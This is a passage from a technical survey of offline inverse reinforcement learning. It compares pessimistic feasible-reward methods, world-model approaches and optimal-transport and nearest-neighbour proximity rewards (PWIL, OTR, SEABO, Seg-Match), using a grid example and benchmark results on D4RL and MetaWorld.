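In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, pessimism means assigning low value to actions that the data hardly cover. PIRLO applies this idea to sets of rewards by excluding doubtful rewards from its certain set and keeping them in its possible set. Given enough expert recordings to include every state that the expert visits, with high probability every reward in the certain set is feasible and every reward outside the possible set is infeasible. IRLO has this property only in the limit of unlimited data.

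How much data this takes depends on how close the expert's options are in value. Under the reward for being at (2,1) after the first move, waiting is worth 0.1 + x, where x is the probability that a wait moves the learner there, and the expert is optimal as long as x is at most 0.9. Two logged waits that both left the learner in place are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that x is within this limit. If the coin were worth 0.99, x would have to be at most 0.01, and the same calculation would require about 300 such waits. PIRLO's general-purpose bounds are more conservative but behave similarly.

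The theoretical bounds are very different for the two data sets. The number of expert trajectories needed doesn't depend on the accuracy the user wants. The trajectories only have to include every state the expert visits, so the number depends on the rarest state. If the expert passes through a state in one episode out of a hundred, about 300 trajectories give a 95% chance of including it. If the expert always follows the same route on a deterministic grid, one trajectory is enough.

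The number of trajectories needed in the second data set grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes four times as many. It also grows with the number of state-action pairs the data set covers and with a power of the episode length. PIRLO's guarantee adds a term that grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the term by 64. This term is also larger when the second data set rarely contains the expert's actions. For convenience, the analysis assumes that the data set contains each of these actions with some positive probability, though pooling the two data sets would make this assumption unnecessary.

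### A check on highway driving

PIRLO sorts rewards into certain, possible and infeasible, so it can check rewards from other sources, such as a designer's guess or the output of another IRL algorithm. Lazzati and colleagues tried this on recordings of ten people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. They reduced 25 traffic measurements to five coarse features, which gave 80 states, and used three actions (turn left, turn right and continue). They treated each driver in turn as the expert and pooled all ten drivers' trajectories to form the second data set.

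Of the three rewards tested, the copying reward, which was positive for the driver's own actions, was certain for all ten drivers. A hand-made driving reward that penalised changing lane, having a car in front and having the right-hand lane occupied was possible for six drivers and certain for none. The negative of that reward, which favours what a driver would want to avoid, was infeasible for all ten.

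The check rejected an absurd reward, but the only reward it certified amounts to behavioral cloning. It would be unwise to conclude much more, because the coarse states made the drivers look less consistent than they were, and Lazzati and colleagues removed some trajectories that conflicted with the algorithm's assumptions. If they had kept those trajectories, even the cloning reward would not have been certified.

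### Pessimism about individual rewards

The first offline algorithm with a guarantee came slightly earlier, from Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* They kept the older definition, with the expert optimal in every state, and generated the feasible rewards from a formula:

r(s, a) = V(s) − E[V(s′) | s, a] − A(s, a) · 1[a is not an expert action].

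Here V can be any function of the state and step, A any nonnegative function, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The terms with V are potential shaping, and A is how much the learner loses by departing from the expert. Every choice of V and A gives a feasible reward.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism, estimates the unknown quantities from the data and then subtracts a penalty, which is largest for actions that rarely or never appear in the data. With high probability, the estimated reward is then never higher than the true one for the same V and A. If the two rewards are also close along one near-optimal policy, a learner that trains on the estimate does nearly as well on the true reward.

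For this to work, the data must cover that policy. Zhao and colleagues compare how often each combination of state, action and step occurs under the policy and in the data, and require the average ratio to stay below some constant. Recordings of the demonstrated route satisfy this condition for the expert's own policy but not for up, up, right, right, where the ratio involves division by zero and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. In the general setting, the data must also include the expert's choice, or at least a judgment of the logged action, in every state that the other policy visited. Old logs seldom include such labels, but no extra labels are needed if the expert generated the data.

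Under these conditions, inferring a reward requires a similar number of episodes to ordinary offline reinforcement learning, and a lower bound nearly matches that number. In this sense, Zhao and colleagues answer the question in their title with "not much harder".

As a side effect, the penalty can turn the estimated reward into a version of the copying reward. Suppose the learner has many recordings of the demonstrated route and nothing else, and sets V and A to zero, so that the true reward is zero everywhere. The penalty fades on the four recorded moves but stays at its maximum for all others.

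Lazzati and colleagues object that Zhao's rewards make the expert only approximately optimal, and only when the data resemble the expert's behaviour, although a reward that makes the expert exactly optimal is always available, whatever the data cover. The objection is fair, but the exact reward they give is the copying reward, which can be found without an algorithm.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, use expert trajectories alone. They define the feasible set with linear constraints, which make it easy to search, unlike the awkwardly shaped set that results from the penalties of Zhao and colleagues. Their method assigns zero reward to any action that isn't in the data. To avoid a reward that is zero everywhere, they suggest choosing the one with the largest gap between the expert and, for example, a random policy. On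 the grid, this would again produce the copying reward, with the maximum on each of the four recorded moves and zero everywhere else.

### Learning a model of the world first

If unlabelled data are plentiful, the learner can use them to learn the effects of actions before inferring a reward. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-stage method. The first stage trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. The uncertainty in these predictions becomes a penalty, which is large where data are sparse.

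The second stage searches for a reward whose optimal policy in the learned world, with the penalty included, gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability. As in the entropy-regularised methods above, the policy also gets a bonus for randomness. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy a little and adjusting the reward, raising it along an expert trajectory and lowering it along one that the current policy produces in the learned world. When the policy behaves like the expert, the two changes cancel on average.

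Zeng and colleagues prove that the transition data need to cover only the states and actions that the expert visits. This is consistent with Proposition 8.1 because their theorem compares the learned reward with the reward that best explains the expert within the learned world model. It doesn't guarantee that the learned reward would make the expert optimal in the real world, where unrecorded actions may have different effects.

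On the grid, a world model trained only on the demonstration would penalize every action outside it. If the penalty were large enough, the best policy would follow the recorded route even with zero reward everywhere, so the reward would not be needed to explain the route. Wider data coverage removes the penalty, so the reward is needed to explain why the expert took that route.

The experiments used three simulated bodies (a hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah"), three sets of unlabelled data for each, and 5,000 expert demonstrations. The method had the highest average return on all three datasets for the walker and the half-cheetah, but on none for the hopper. For the half-cheetah, its return rose from 7,641 with medium-quality data to 11,231 when the data also included expert behaviour, compared with 4,472 for cloning and 12,175 for the expert. For the hopper with medium-quality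 data, cloning returned 2,801 and the method 2,453.

These results fit the theory, since the data with the best coverage of the expert's states gave the best returns for all three bodies. They are weaker evidence about learning from a single demonstration. Zeng and colleagues also used a reward learned with one data set to label another, and trained a policy on the labels with similar success. This is some evidence that the reward captured more than the peculiarities of the first data set, although both sets came from the same simulated bodies.

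*RENEW* (2026) explains that a policy that plans inside a learned model will seek out transitions that the model gets wrong, because the errors can make them look better than they are. The penalty is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) avoids the problem by learning values directly from the fixed data, without simulated trajectories. It pushes the values of the expert's actions above those of the alternatives. A value includes future rewards, so a coin that the expert passes up can in principle still carry a reward, but the data still have to show what happens to a learner who takes it.

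### Offline results since 2025

*Reward Compatibility* also contains an offline algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, which estimates the best and worst gaps for a given reward. It uses the same backward calculation as IRLO and has a similar guarantee, which covers only problems with finitely many states. Lazzati and colleagues show that no algorithm can efficiently learn the full feasible set in large or continuous state spaces, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their method of scoring one reward at a time avoids this problem for learners that can explore, but they leave the offline case open.

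*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents an offline algorithm for large problems, tested on grids and language models. The method intersects the feasible sets of several imperfect demonstrators, and the intersection can shrink when a new demonstrator visits states and actions that the others missed.

To train a policy, a learner has to pick one reward from the set the data determine. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes the centroid, which is the average over the set, and derives a formula for it when the expert is deterministic. This average depends on how much weight each reward gets before the data are seen, so in the grid example someone still has to choose a prior probability that the expert cared about the corner.

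## Rewarding closeness to a single demonstration

Many offline methods avoid choosing a prior over rewards by using a proximity reward, which is higher for logged steps closer to the demonstration. Two of these methods, OTR and SEABO, used one demonstration and roughly matched or beat training on the true reward in their original papers. But on the grid, simple versions of both rewards rank some failed episodes above successful ones.

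### From exact copying to closeness

The simplest fixed reward for imitation is 1 for any state and action that occur together in the demonstration and 0 for everything else. This is the copying reward from earlier with 1 added at every step. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) proved that with enough data, maximising this reward reproduces a deterministic expert in a task with finitely many states. A learner can earn 1 only by taking the expert's action, so one that earns it at nearly every step must behave like the expert for long stretches.

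The number of recorded steps needed is at least

max(800·|S|, 450·log(2/δ)) · τ³ / η²,

where |S| is the number of states, δ the permitted chance of failure, η the permitted gap between the two occupancies, and τ a measure of how long the expert's behaviour takes to become independent of where it started. With nine states, τ = 1, a gap of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to 720,000 steps. Like the bound of Abbeel and Ng, this is a worst-case figure.

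The proof doesn't extend to experts who choose their actions at random. Ciosek points out that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so maximising such a reward may not reproduce an expert who picks among the six routes at random.

A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the exact-match reward would nearly always be 0. For continuous tasks, Ciosek replaced it with 1 minus the squared distance to the nearest recorded state and action, and acknowledged that the guarantee no longer held. The learner can collect this relaxed reward for being near the expert's data without doing what the expert did. It still worked well on four simulated robots. On the hopper, the learner's true return rose almost in proportion to the relaxed reward early in training.

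### PWIL

A nearest-point reward lets the learner match the same recorded point over and over. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) prevents this by giving each recorded point a limited capacity. PWIL, the forerunner of OTR, trains online, with the learner acting in a simulator.

PWIL is based on optimal transport, which moves one distribution of mass onto another while minimizing the total mass times distance. Each of the learner's T steps has mass 1/T, and each of the D expert points has room for 1/D. When the learner takes a step, PWIL moves that step's mass to the nearest expert points that still have room. The smaller the mass times the distance moved, the higher the reward. If T = D, each expert point is removed after one use.

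The pairing with the smallest total distance can only be found once the episode is over, so PWIL works greedily, pairing each cell the learner visits with the nearest demonstration cell still available. The resulting total can be larger than the optimum. Take the route right, up, right, up on the grid, and use the Manhattan distance (the number of columns plus the number of rows between two cells). The first two cells match the demonstration exactly. PWIL then pairs (2,2) with (3,2), one step away. When the learner reaches (3,2), that demonstration cell is already taken, and (3,1) and (3,3) are equally near. Choosing (3,1) gives a total distance of 2, which is the optimum. Choosing (3,3) gives 4, because the learner's last cell must then be paired with (3,1), two steps away.

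PWIL was the first method to make a simulated humanoid run consistently from a single demonstration, even though Dadashi and colleagues kept only one in twenty of the demonstration's steps. When they removed the capacity limit, leaving a plain nearest-point reward, performance fell significantly on three of the six bodies (the ant, the walker and the half-cheetah). They note that a learner can stay among the expert's states without visiting them as often as the expert does.

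### OTR, step by step

Offline episodes are already complete, so Luo and colleagues could compute the transport plan over a whole episode instead of building it greedily. Their method, Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR), uses only states and handles each logged episode separately.

The first step is to compute a cost matrix C, where the entry C(t, t′) is the distance between state t of the logged episode and state t′ of the demonstration. Luo and colleagues use cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two state vectors. For two episodes of 1,000 steps, the matrix has a million entries.

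The second step is a transport plan μ, where μ(t, t′) is the mass sent from logged state t to demonstration state t′. Each of the T logged states sends out a total of 1/T, and each of the T′ demonstration states receives 1/T′. Among all plans that satisfy these conditions, OTR looks for the one that minimises

Σ C(t, t′) · μ(t, t′).

Solving this exactly is slow for long episodes. OTR adds a small bonus for spreading the mass, which allows it to use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which is much faster.

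The third step divides the total cost among the logged states. State t receives the reward

r(t) = −Σ C(t, t′) · μ(t, t′),

summed over the demonstration states t′. A state close to its partners gets a reward near zero, and a distant one gets a more negative reward.

Finally, OTR squashes the rewards with an exponential. For the simulated running tasks, the formula is 5 · exp(5 · T · r(t) / |A|), where |A| is the number of action dimensions. Multiplying by T cancels the 1/T in the plan, so the exponent depends on the average distance from a state to the demonstration states it is matched with. The half-cheetah has six action dimensions and cosine distance ranges from 0 to 2, so its rewards range from 5 for a perfect match down to about 0.94. Labelling a million steps took about one minute on a graphics card.

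### SEABO, step by step

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SEABO*, went back to the nearest point and dropped the capacity limit. They assume that a transition is near-optimal if it lies close to the expert's trajectory. Their method stores the demonstration's transitions (s, a, s′), each made up of a state, an action and the next state, in a search tree. For every logged transition it finds the nearest stored one, measures the Euclidean distance d between them, and assigns the reward

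r = α · exp(−β · d / |A|).

The usual settings for the running tasks are α = 1 and β = 0.5. An exact copy of a demonstrated transition receives a reward of 1. With six action dimensions, the reward falls to about 0.37 at a distance of 12.

SEABO labels each transition without looking at the rest of the episode, so it can label fragments of episodes. OTR needs whole episodes, since a state's label depends on how the other states are matched to the demonstration. Both methods have the practical advantage of not training a discriminator, the classifier that adversarial IRL and many distribution-matching methods rely on, which can be unstable and needs tuning. Another advantage is that both let the user choose the offline learner.

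### Both rules on the grid

The table below shows how simplified versions of the two rules treat several equally good routes through the grid. Both versions use Manhattan distance between cells, compare states only, and leave out the squashing. The transport totals have not been divided by five, the number of states in an episode.

| Moves | Reaches (3,3)? | Nearest-neighbour total | Transport total |
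|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, up, up (demonstrated) | yes | 0 | 0 |
| right, up, right, up | yes | −1 | −2 |
| right, up, up, right | yes | −2 | −4 |
| up, right, right, up | yes | −2 | −4 |
| up, right, up, right | yes | −3 | −6 |
| up, up, right, right | yes | −4 | −8 |
| right, right, up, wait | no | 0 | −1 |
| right, right, wait, wait | no | 0 | −3 |
| wait, wait, wait, wait | no | 0 | −10 |

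The nearest-neighbour totals come from the four cells outside the demonstration. Cells (1,2), (2,2) and (2,3) are each one step from the nearest demonstrated cell, and (1,3) is two steps away. The mirror-image route (up, up, right, right) passes through (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3), so it loses 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

A learner that waits at the start for the whole episode scores 0, the same as the demonstration, because (1,1) is a demonstrated cell and the rule does not penalize staying there. Of the 81 sequences of moves, 23 stay on demonstrated cells and score 0, but only one of those 23 reaches the goal.

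Under the transport rule, each demonstrated cell can be used only once. For all nine sequences in the table, pairing the cells in order, first with first, second with second, and so on, gives the smallest possible total distance. For the mirror-image route, the distances are 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0, which add up to 8. No plan has a smaller total, because column minus row adds up to 4 along the demonstration and −4 along the mirror image, and it can differ between two cells by at most their Manhattan distance.

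Waiting at the start now scores −(0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = −10, so transport corrects the worst mistake of the nearest-neighbour rule. But a route that stops at the corner (3,1) still scores well. Its first three cells match the demonstration exactly, and its two remaining visits to (3,1) are paired with (3,2) and (3,3), at distances of 1 and 2. Its total of −3 is higher than that of four of the six successful routes, although it ends two cells short of the goal. Stopping one cell short scores higher than every success except the demonstration. Both failures share most of their cells with the demonstration, while the other successful routes differ from it in cells that have no effect on the true return.

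The total doesn't always determine the reward for each step. On the route right, up, right, up, an optimal plan can assign both units to (2,2), or one each to (2,2) and (3,2). In the second case, the learner is penalized for visiting (3,2), a demonstrated cell. The table leaves out the squashing partly because the squashed total depends on how the plan divides the units.

SEABO itself favours waiting less than the table suggests, because it also compares actions and next states. Suppose the nearest-neighbour rule compares pairs of successive cells and adds the two distances. Each wait at (1,1) then scores −1, so an episode that never moves totals −4. The successful routes score 0, −4, −6, −6, −8 and −12, so never moving ties with the second-best success and beats the other four. Including the action would lower the score for waiting further, by an amount that depends on how heavily the designer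 weights a wrong action.

### Several demonstrations

One remedy is to record demonstrations of more routes. OTR solves a separate transport problem for each demonstration and keeps the reward labels from the one that gives the logged episode the highest total reward. An episode therefore only has to resemble one demonstration to score well.

If the expert also demonstrates the mirror-image route, the two outer routes both score 0 under the transport rule. The routes right-up-right-up and up-right-up-right score −2, and the other two still score −4, below the −3 for stopping at the corner. With all six routes demonstrated, every success scores 0 and every failure scores less, which is the right ranking. But this requires demonstrating every good route, and larger tasks can have far too many to demonstrate.

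Pooling the states of all the demonstrations into one distribution would be worse. If the two outer routes are pooled equally, each has to send half its mass to cells on the other, and scores −4. The undemonstrated route right, up, up, right scores −2 because it lies between them. A single episode can't reproduce a mixture of two routes, so it makes sense for OTR to treat the demonstrations as alternatives.

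The drawback is that the labels don't reflect how often the expert takes each route. An expert who splits evenly between the two outer routes produces the same labels as one who takes the first route 90% of the time, as long as both routes are recorded. This matters if the aim is to reproduce the expert's behaviour, but not if the aim is a high return.

SEABO searches all the demonstrations together, so the nearest match can come from a different demonstration at every step. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) mentions the alternative of combining demonstrations through a barycentre, the transport version of an average. This can reduce noise when the demonstrations are variations on one solution, but an average of two routes around an obstacle may pass through it.

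### Results on D4RL

Both methods were tested on D4RL, a standard collection of logged data for offline reinforcement learning. The main comparison uses nine data sets for the hopper, walker and half-cheetah. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100, then added up across the data sets. The learner in the table is implicit Q-learning (IQL), a popular offline algorithm. Each labelling method had one demonstration.

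| Rewards used for training | Nine running data sets | Six maze data sets | Eight robot-hand data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 692.4 | 378.0 | 116.4 |
| OTR | 685.5 | 384.0 | 122.2 |
| SEABO | 713.3 | 400.8 | 153.6 |

These results were strong at the time. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the best other labelling method scored 588.5 on the running data. With TD3+BC, another offline learner, SEABO scored 723.5, compared with 692.3 for the true reward and 656.9 for OTR. SEABO kept most of its performance when the demonstration contained no actions, with a total score of 707.6.

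Most of SEABO's lead over the true reward comes from two data sets. A single hopper data set accounts for 14.7 of the 20.9 points on the running tasks, and one pen-turning data set accounts for 23.6 of the 37.2 points on the robot hand. Closeness clearly worked well on this data, but these results are not enough to conclude that it is a better reward than the true one.

The way the demonstration was chosen also helped. For the running tasks, both teams took the trajectory with the highest true return from the data set the learner trained on. They therefore used the true reward to choose the demonstration, though not to label the data. Calling some of these demonstrations "expert" also overstates their quality. The best trajectory in the medium-quality half-cheetah data scores only 45.0, and the learner trained with SEABO reached 44.8.

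Cloning only the best tenth of the episodes, ranked by true return, scored 666.2 on the running tasks, compared with 466.7 for cloning all of them. Much of the gain therefore comes from telling good episodes from bad ones. The good episodes within one of these data sets probably look much alike, so distance from the best one is a reasonable guide to quality. The grid is harder because successful episodes can look very different from one another.

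An ablation by Luo and colleagues also suggests that a flawed reward can still score well on the benchmark. They replaced the optimal plan with a uniform one, which compares every logged state equally with all the demonstration's states. The total score was still 661.0, and most of the drop came from one hopper data set. On the grid, the uniform plan scores stopping at the corner higher than the demonstration itself (−7 against −8), because (3,1) is on average the closest cell to the rest of the route. Dong and colleagues later looked for the minimum that such a reward needs.

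This may also explain why SEABO does well without the capacity limit that PWIL needed. An online learner can discover that standing near a demonstrated state earns reward, but an offline learner is usually kept close to the behaviour in its log, so it has little chance to exploit this loophole if the log contains no examples of standing still. A log with many idle or half-finished episodes would be a harder test for SEABO.

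Adding demonstrations made little difference. Going from one to ten raised the total score on the running tasks from 685.5 to 694.3 for OTR and from 713.3 to 716.1 for SEABO, while both methods lost a few points on the robot hand. On the maze and robot-hand data, Luo and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues found that their methods performed comparably to training with the true reward, largely regardless of the number of demonstrations. But ten recordings of similar behaviour provide little evidence about tasks with several different solutions.

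In the maze experiments, Luo and colleagues show that OTR gives the highest rewards to the trajectories nearest the demonstrated path, and they describe it as having "correctly" done so. That is correct as a measure of similarity, but if another corridor leads to the goal just as well, the reward labels will penalise trajectories that take it.

### The distance is part of the task description

A proximity reward saves the designer from writing a reward function, but the designer still has to choose the distance, and this choice can determine which behaviour earns the highest reward. Zhu and colleagues call the cost in optimal transport "a modelling choice, not a numerical detail".

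Cosine distance suited the running robots but would be a poor choice for the grid. The vectors (1,1) and (3,3) point in the same direction, so the cosine distance between the start and the goal is zero. Waiting at the start then has a transport total of −0.18, higher than up-right-up-right at −0.25 and the mirror-image route at −0.39. With Manhattan distance, waiting scored far below every route that reached the goal. Such coincidences are rarer in real robot states, which have many more coordinates, but cosine distance always ignores the magnitude of the state vector.

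A better distance can also solve the problem. Suppose the designer describes each cell only by the sum of its column and row numbers, which measures progress towards the goal. All six successful routes then produce the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the transport rule gives each of them 0. Every failed episode scores below 0 because it never reaches 6. One demonstration is enough to rank every success above every failure, but only because the designer already knew that progress matters and the route doesn't. The nearest-neighbour rule on states still gives 0 for waiting at the start, whatever features the designer picks.

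The distance also depends on the units of each coordinate. PWIL divides each coordinate by its spread in the expert's data, so that those with large values don't dominate the distance. When Dadashi and colleagues used plain Euclidean distance instead, performance dropped significantly on every body except the hopper. The same problem arises in SEABO when it combines states and actions. Lyu and colleagues considered multiplying the state by a weight, but this would have added a setting to tune for each data set. They found that it worked well to include the next state, so that the state in effect counts twice and the action once.

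Images have no obvious distance measure. In a door-opening task, Dadashi and colleagues trained a network to align video frames from 25 human demonstrations and measured distances between the network's outputs. The learner solved the task consistently, even though the door moved between episodes, but learning the distance took far more than one demonstration.

The squashing function also contains assumptions. SEABO's rewards on the running tasks are always positive, so a learner earns reward for every extra step it stays upright, however little it resembles the expert. In the mazes, Lyu and colleagues subtract 1, so every step earns a negative reward unless it copies a demonstrated transition exactly. Subtracting a constant like this can change which policy is best when the learner's actions affect how long an episode lasts.

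SEABO's results also depended heavily on the search software. Two exact search methods gave totals of 713.3 and 712.1, but HNSW, a faster approximate method, gave 386.4. Lyu and colleagues found that only a small share of the data received high rewards with HNSW, and suggested that its settings might need tuning. Closeness can also be too coarse a measure. They report weak results on furniture assembly, where a part slightly out of place may be close to the demonstration and still not fit.

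The setting they consider most important is β, which controls how quickly the reward falls with distance. On one hopper data set β = 5 gave the best results, but the same value did badly on a half-cheetah and a walker data set. They recommend trying 0.5, 1 and 5 and keeping the best. This is easy on a benchmark, where the simulator gives the true return of each trained policy, but a user with only a fixed log and one demonstration has no such score for comparing policies.

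## A test of four closeness rules on 32 benchmarks

OTR and SEABO differ in several ways at once, so comparing their scores does not show which part of a closeness reward makes it effective. In a study first posted in June 2025 and since revised, Dong and colleagues separated the choice of how to measure a state's closeness to the demonstration from the choice of whether to count the order of the states. They tested the four combinations on 23 offline data sets and nine online robot tasks.

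### Four rules from two choices

All four rules have the form

r(sᵢ) = −Σ wᵢⱼ · c(sᵢ, sⱼᵉ),

where c is the distance from the learner's state sᵢ to the demonstration state sⱼᵉ. The weights wᵢⱼ determine which demonstration states count.

| | Order ignored | Order counts |
|---|---|---|
| Transport plan | OT | TemporalOT |
| Nearest state | Min-Dist | Seg-Match |

OT is the rule from OTR. Min-Dist is the nearest-neighbour rule applied to states alone:

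r(sₜ) = −min Dist(sₜ, sᵉ), over all states sᵉ in the demonstration.

Seg-Match cuts the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the learner's episode has steps, as evenly as possible. It compares the state at step t only with segment Γₜ:

r(sₜ) = −min Dist(sₜ, sᵉ), over the states sᵉ in Γₜ.

If the demonstration has 1,000 states and the episode has 500, each segment holds two states. If the lengths are equal, each segment holds one. If the episode is longer than the demonstration, Seg-Match compares the extra steps with the demonstration's last state.

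*Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) introduces TemporalOT, which keeps the transport plan but lets step i send mass only to demonstration steps within a fixed window around i. It also replaces the distance between two states with an average over the next few steps of both trajectories, so that a single chance resemblance has less effect. Like Seg-Match, it assumes the learner moves at about the expert's speed.

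The argument for temporal alignment is that OT treats an episode as an unordered set of states. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) gives the example of a learner that moves anticlockwise when the task is to move clockwise. If the learner on the grid could start at (3,3) and follow the demonstrated route backwards, it would visit the same five cells. OT and Min-Dist would then both give it 0, the same as the demonstration, while Seg-Match would give it −12.

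With the grid's actual moves, the column and row numbers never decrease, so pairing the cells in order is an optimal transport plan for all 81 sequences, and Seg-Match gives each sequence the same total as OT. The mirror-image route still scores −8, lower than the −3 for stopping at the corner (3,1). Temporal alignment corrects confusion about the stage of the task, but it doesn't help with a good route that nobody demonstrated.

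### Offline results

The offline tests used cosine distance and one demonstration for each D4RL data set. The table gives total scores. IQL is the learner from the earlier comparison of OTR and SEABO, and ReBRAC is a stronger learner.

| Learner and data | True reward | OT | TemporalOT | Seg-Match | Min-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, nine running sets | 709.10 | 661.62 | 695.34 | 708.73 | 679.33 |
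| IQL, eight robot-hand sets | 147.85 | 137.14 | 139.89 | 133.65 | 128.97 |
| IQL, six maze sets | 390.30 | 385.15 | 382.73 | 383.93 | 403.85 |
| ReBRAC, nine running sets | 796.2 | 752.46 | 759.11 | 758.85 | 758.11 |

With IQL, Seg-Match scores about the same as the true reward on the running data, and the two rules that use order come first and second. OT trails Seg-Match mainly on two data sets, the hopper and walker replay data, which contain a wide mix of behaviour. The ranking also depends on the distance used. When Dong and colleagues switched to Euclidean distance, OT rose to 698.18 and came first, while TemporalOT fell to 660.19 and came last. The offline advantage of temporal alignment is therefore not very robust.

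With ReBRAC, the four rules score within seven points of one another, which supports the view that the simplest rule is usually enough offline. But all four score at least 37 points below the true reward. The gap is much wider on the six mazes and two pen-turning sets, where OT scores 482.47 and Seg-Match 473.07, against 656.5 for the true reward. The researchers ran only these two rules there, with only three random seeds.

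These ReBRAC scores depend on tuning. Dong and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the two penalties that keep ReBRAC near the data, and reported the best setting for each rule and data set. Without this tuning, the totals on the running data ranged from 680.40 for Seg-Match to 748.37 for Min-Dist, and Seg-Match scored 2.36 on one half-cheetah set. Like tuning SEABO's β, this requires the true return.

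Whether a constructed reward beats the true one can depend on the learner. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025), for example, reports 733.2 for its own reward on the running data and 692.4 for the true reward, both with IQL. But ReBRAC scores 796.2 with the true reward. Matching or beating the true reward with IQL may therefore mean only that IQL doesn't make good use of the true reward.

### Staying near the demonstrator's level

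The gap between the four rules and the true reward is clearest on the medium-quality half-cheetah data, where ReBRAC scores between 44.49 and 50.79 with the rules and 65.6 with the true reward. The demonstration, which was the best trajectory in that data set, scores 45.0 according to Lyu and colleagues.

One would expect this from a closeness reward. The true reward for the half-cheetah increases with speed, so a learner that combines good fragments of the log into a faster run gets a higher reward. A closeness reward is highest at the demonstration, so it is lower in the states that a faster run involves and the demonstration doesn't contain.

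The same effect occurs on a longer version of the grid task when the expert is slow. Suppose the expert waits twice at the start and then moves right, right, up, up. A learner that skips the waits reaches (3,3) two moves earlier and stays there. Seg-Match gives the learner −8 and the expert 0. Min-Dist gives both 0, so it neither penalises nor rewards the learner for being faster.

Three of the four rules beat the demonstration on half-cheetah, TemporalOT by nearly six points, so the demonstration's score isn't a strict ceiling. The choice of cosine distance and the learner's regularisation also affect how high it can score. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Dong and colleagues took the true-reward scores from the original ReBRAC paper instead of rerunning the experiments. Still, the three half-cheetah sets account for at least 70% of each rule's shortfall on the running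 data.

This effect is hard to see with IQL. On the same medium-quality data, IQL scores 47.49 with the true reward, barely above the demonstration, and between 43.23 and 45.13 with the closeness rules. If a learner can't go far beyond its data anyway, a reward that discourages it from doing so lowers its score very little.

### Online results on MetaWorld

The online tests used nine tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or pressing a button. The learner had two demonstrations and no other recordings, and practised for a million steps using camera images. The table adds up the success percentages for the nine tasks, so the maximum is 900.

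| Reward | Total success |
|---|---|
| True reward (given only for success) | 187.6 |
| Min-Dist | 0 |
| OT | 391.90 |
| Seg-Match | 413.40 |
| Seg-Match, smoothed over time | 439.50 |
| TemporalOT | 449.61 |

Min-Dist never succeeded at any task. The demonstrations begin near where the learner begins, so the learner already gets almost the maximum reward before it moves. Reaching for the door handle can only lower the reward until the arm comes close to a later part of a demonstration. Staying near the start is therefore a good policy under Min-Dist, just as waiting at (1,1) for the whole episode scores 0 on the grid. Dong and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to rewarding states from the wrong stage of the task, such as the initial ones.

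The paper concludes that online learning makes little or no progress without temporal constraints. OT ignores order and still reaches 87% of TemporalOT's total, which doesn't fit that conclusion. Like PWIL's capacity limit, and unlike Min-Dist, OT penalises a learner that keeps matching the same few demonstration states. These totals suggest that covering the whole demonstration matters most and that following its order adds a smaller improvement.

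That improvement is also uneven. Over five random seeds, Seg-Match without smoothing beat OT on all nine tasks, but on some by less than one percentage point. Smoothing helped mainly on the tasks where results varied most between seeds, such as locking a door.

The true reward did badly here because the learner seldom succeeded by chance, and on four tasks it never succeeded. A closeness reward has an advantage in this setting because it gives feedback at every step. On the two tasks where the true reward worked, it reached about 86%, while the best closeness rule reached 23% on one and 67% on the other.

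### From one demonstration to twenty

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations in the offline setting, running IQL with the top 1, 5, 10 and 20 highest-scoring trajectories in each data set as demonstrations. As in OTR, each logged episode kept the labels from the demonstration that gave it the highest total. Across all the offline benchmarks, scores under OT and Min-Dist declined as demonstrations were added, while scores under TemporalOT and Seg-Match stayed about the same.

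The grid shows how extra demonstrations can weaken a reward. With one demonstration, 23 of the 81 sequences get a reward of 0 under Min-Dist. With all six good routes demonstrated, all 81 do, because every sequence, however often it waits, stays on the cells of some good route. The reward is then the same for successful and unsuccessful sequences. Under Seg-Match, only the six successful sequences get 0, because an episode has to be in the right cell at the right time.

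OT would also rank the episodes correctly in this example, so the example doesn't explain its decline. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to matches between different stages of the task, which become more likely with more demonstrations. The twentieth-best trajectory is also usually worse than the best, which could worsen the results of all four rules, but this doesn't explain why the two rules that use order held steady with the same demonstrations. Luo and colleagues had found that OT did slightly better on the running data with ten demonstrations than with one, so the decline may depend on the data and the training setup.

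Extra demonstrations also make labelling with optimal transport slower. With 20 demonstrations, OT took 48 minutes to label one large maze data set and TemporalOT took 58 minutes, while training IQL on it took 20 minutes.

### The sufficiency theorem

To explain why Min-Dist does so well offline, Dong and colleagues prove a bound on how much better OT can be. Let β be the policy that produced the data, and π(OT) and π(min) the best policies under the two rewards, each with a penalty of strength α for departing from β. Then, with high probability,

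J(π(OT)) − J(π(min)) ≤ [A(β) − A(π(min)) − α · Div(π(min), β)] / (1 − γ) + sampling error,

where Div measures how far one policy departs from another. A(π) is the average of ρ(s, a) · (R(s, a) − r(s, a)) over the states and actions that π visits in the data. Here r is the Min-Dist reward, R is the average OT reward for that state and action, and ρ is the share of cases in which the two rules assign different labels.

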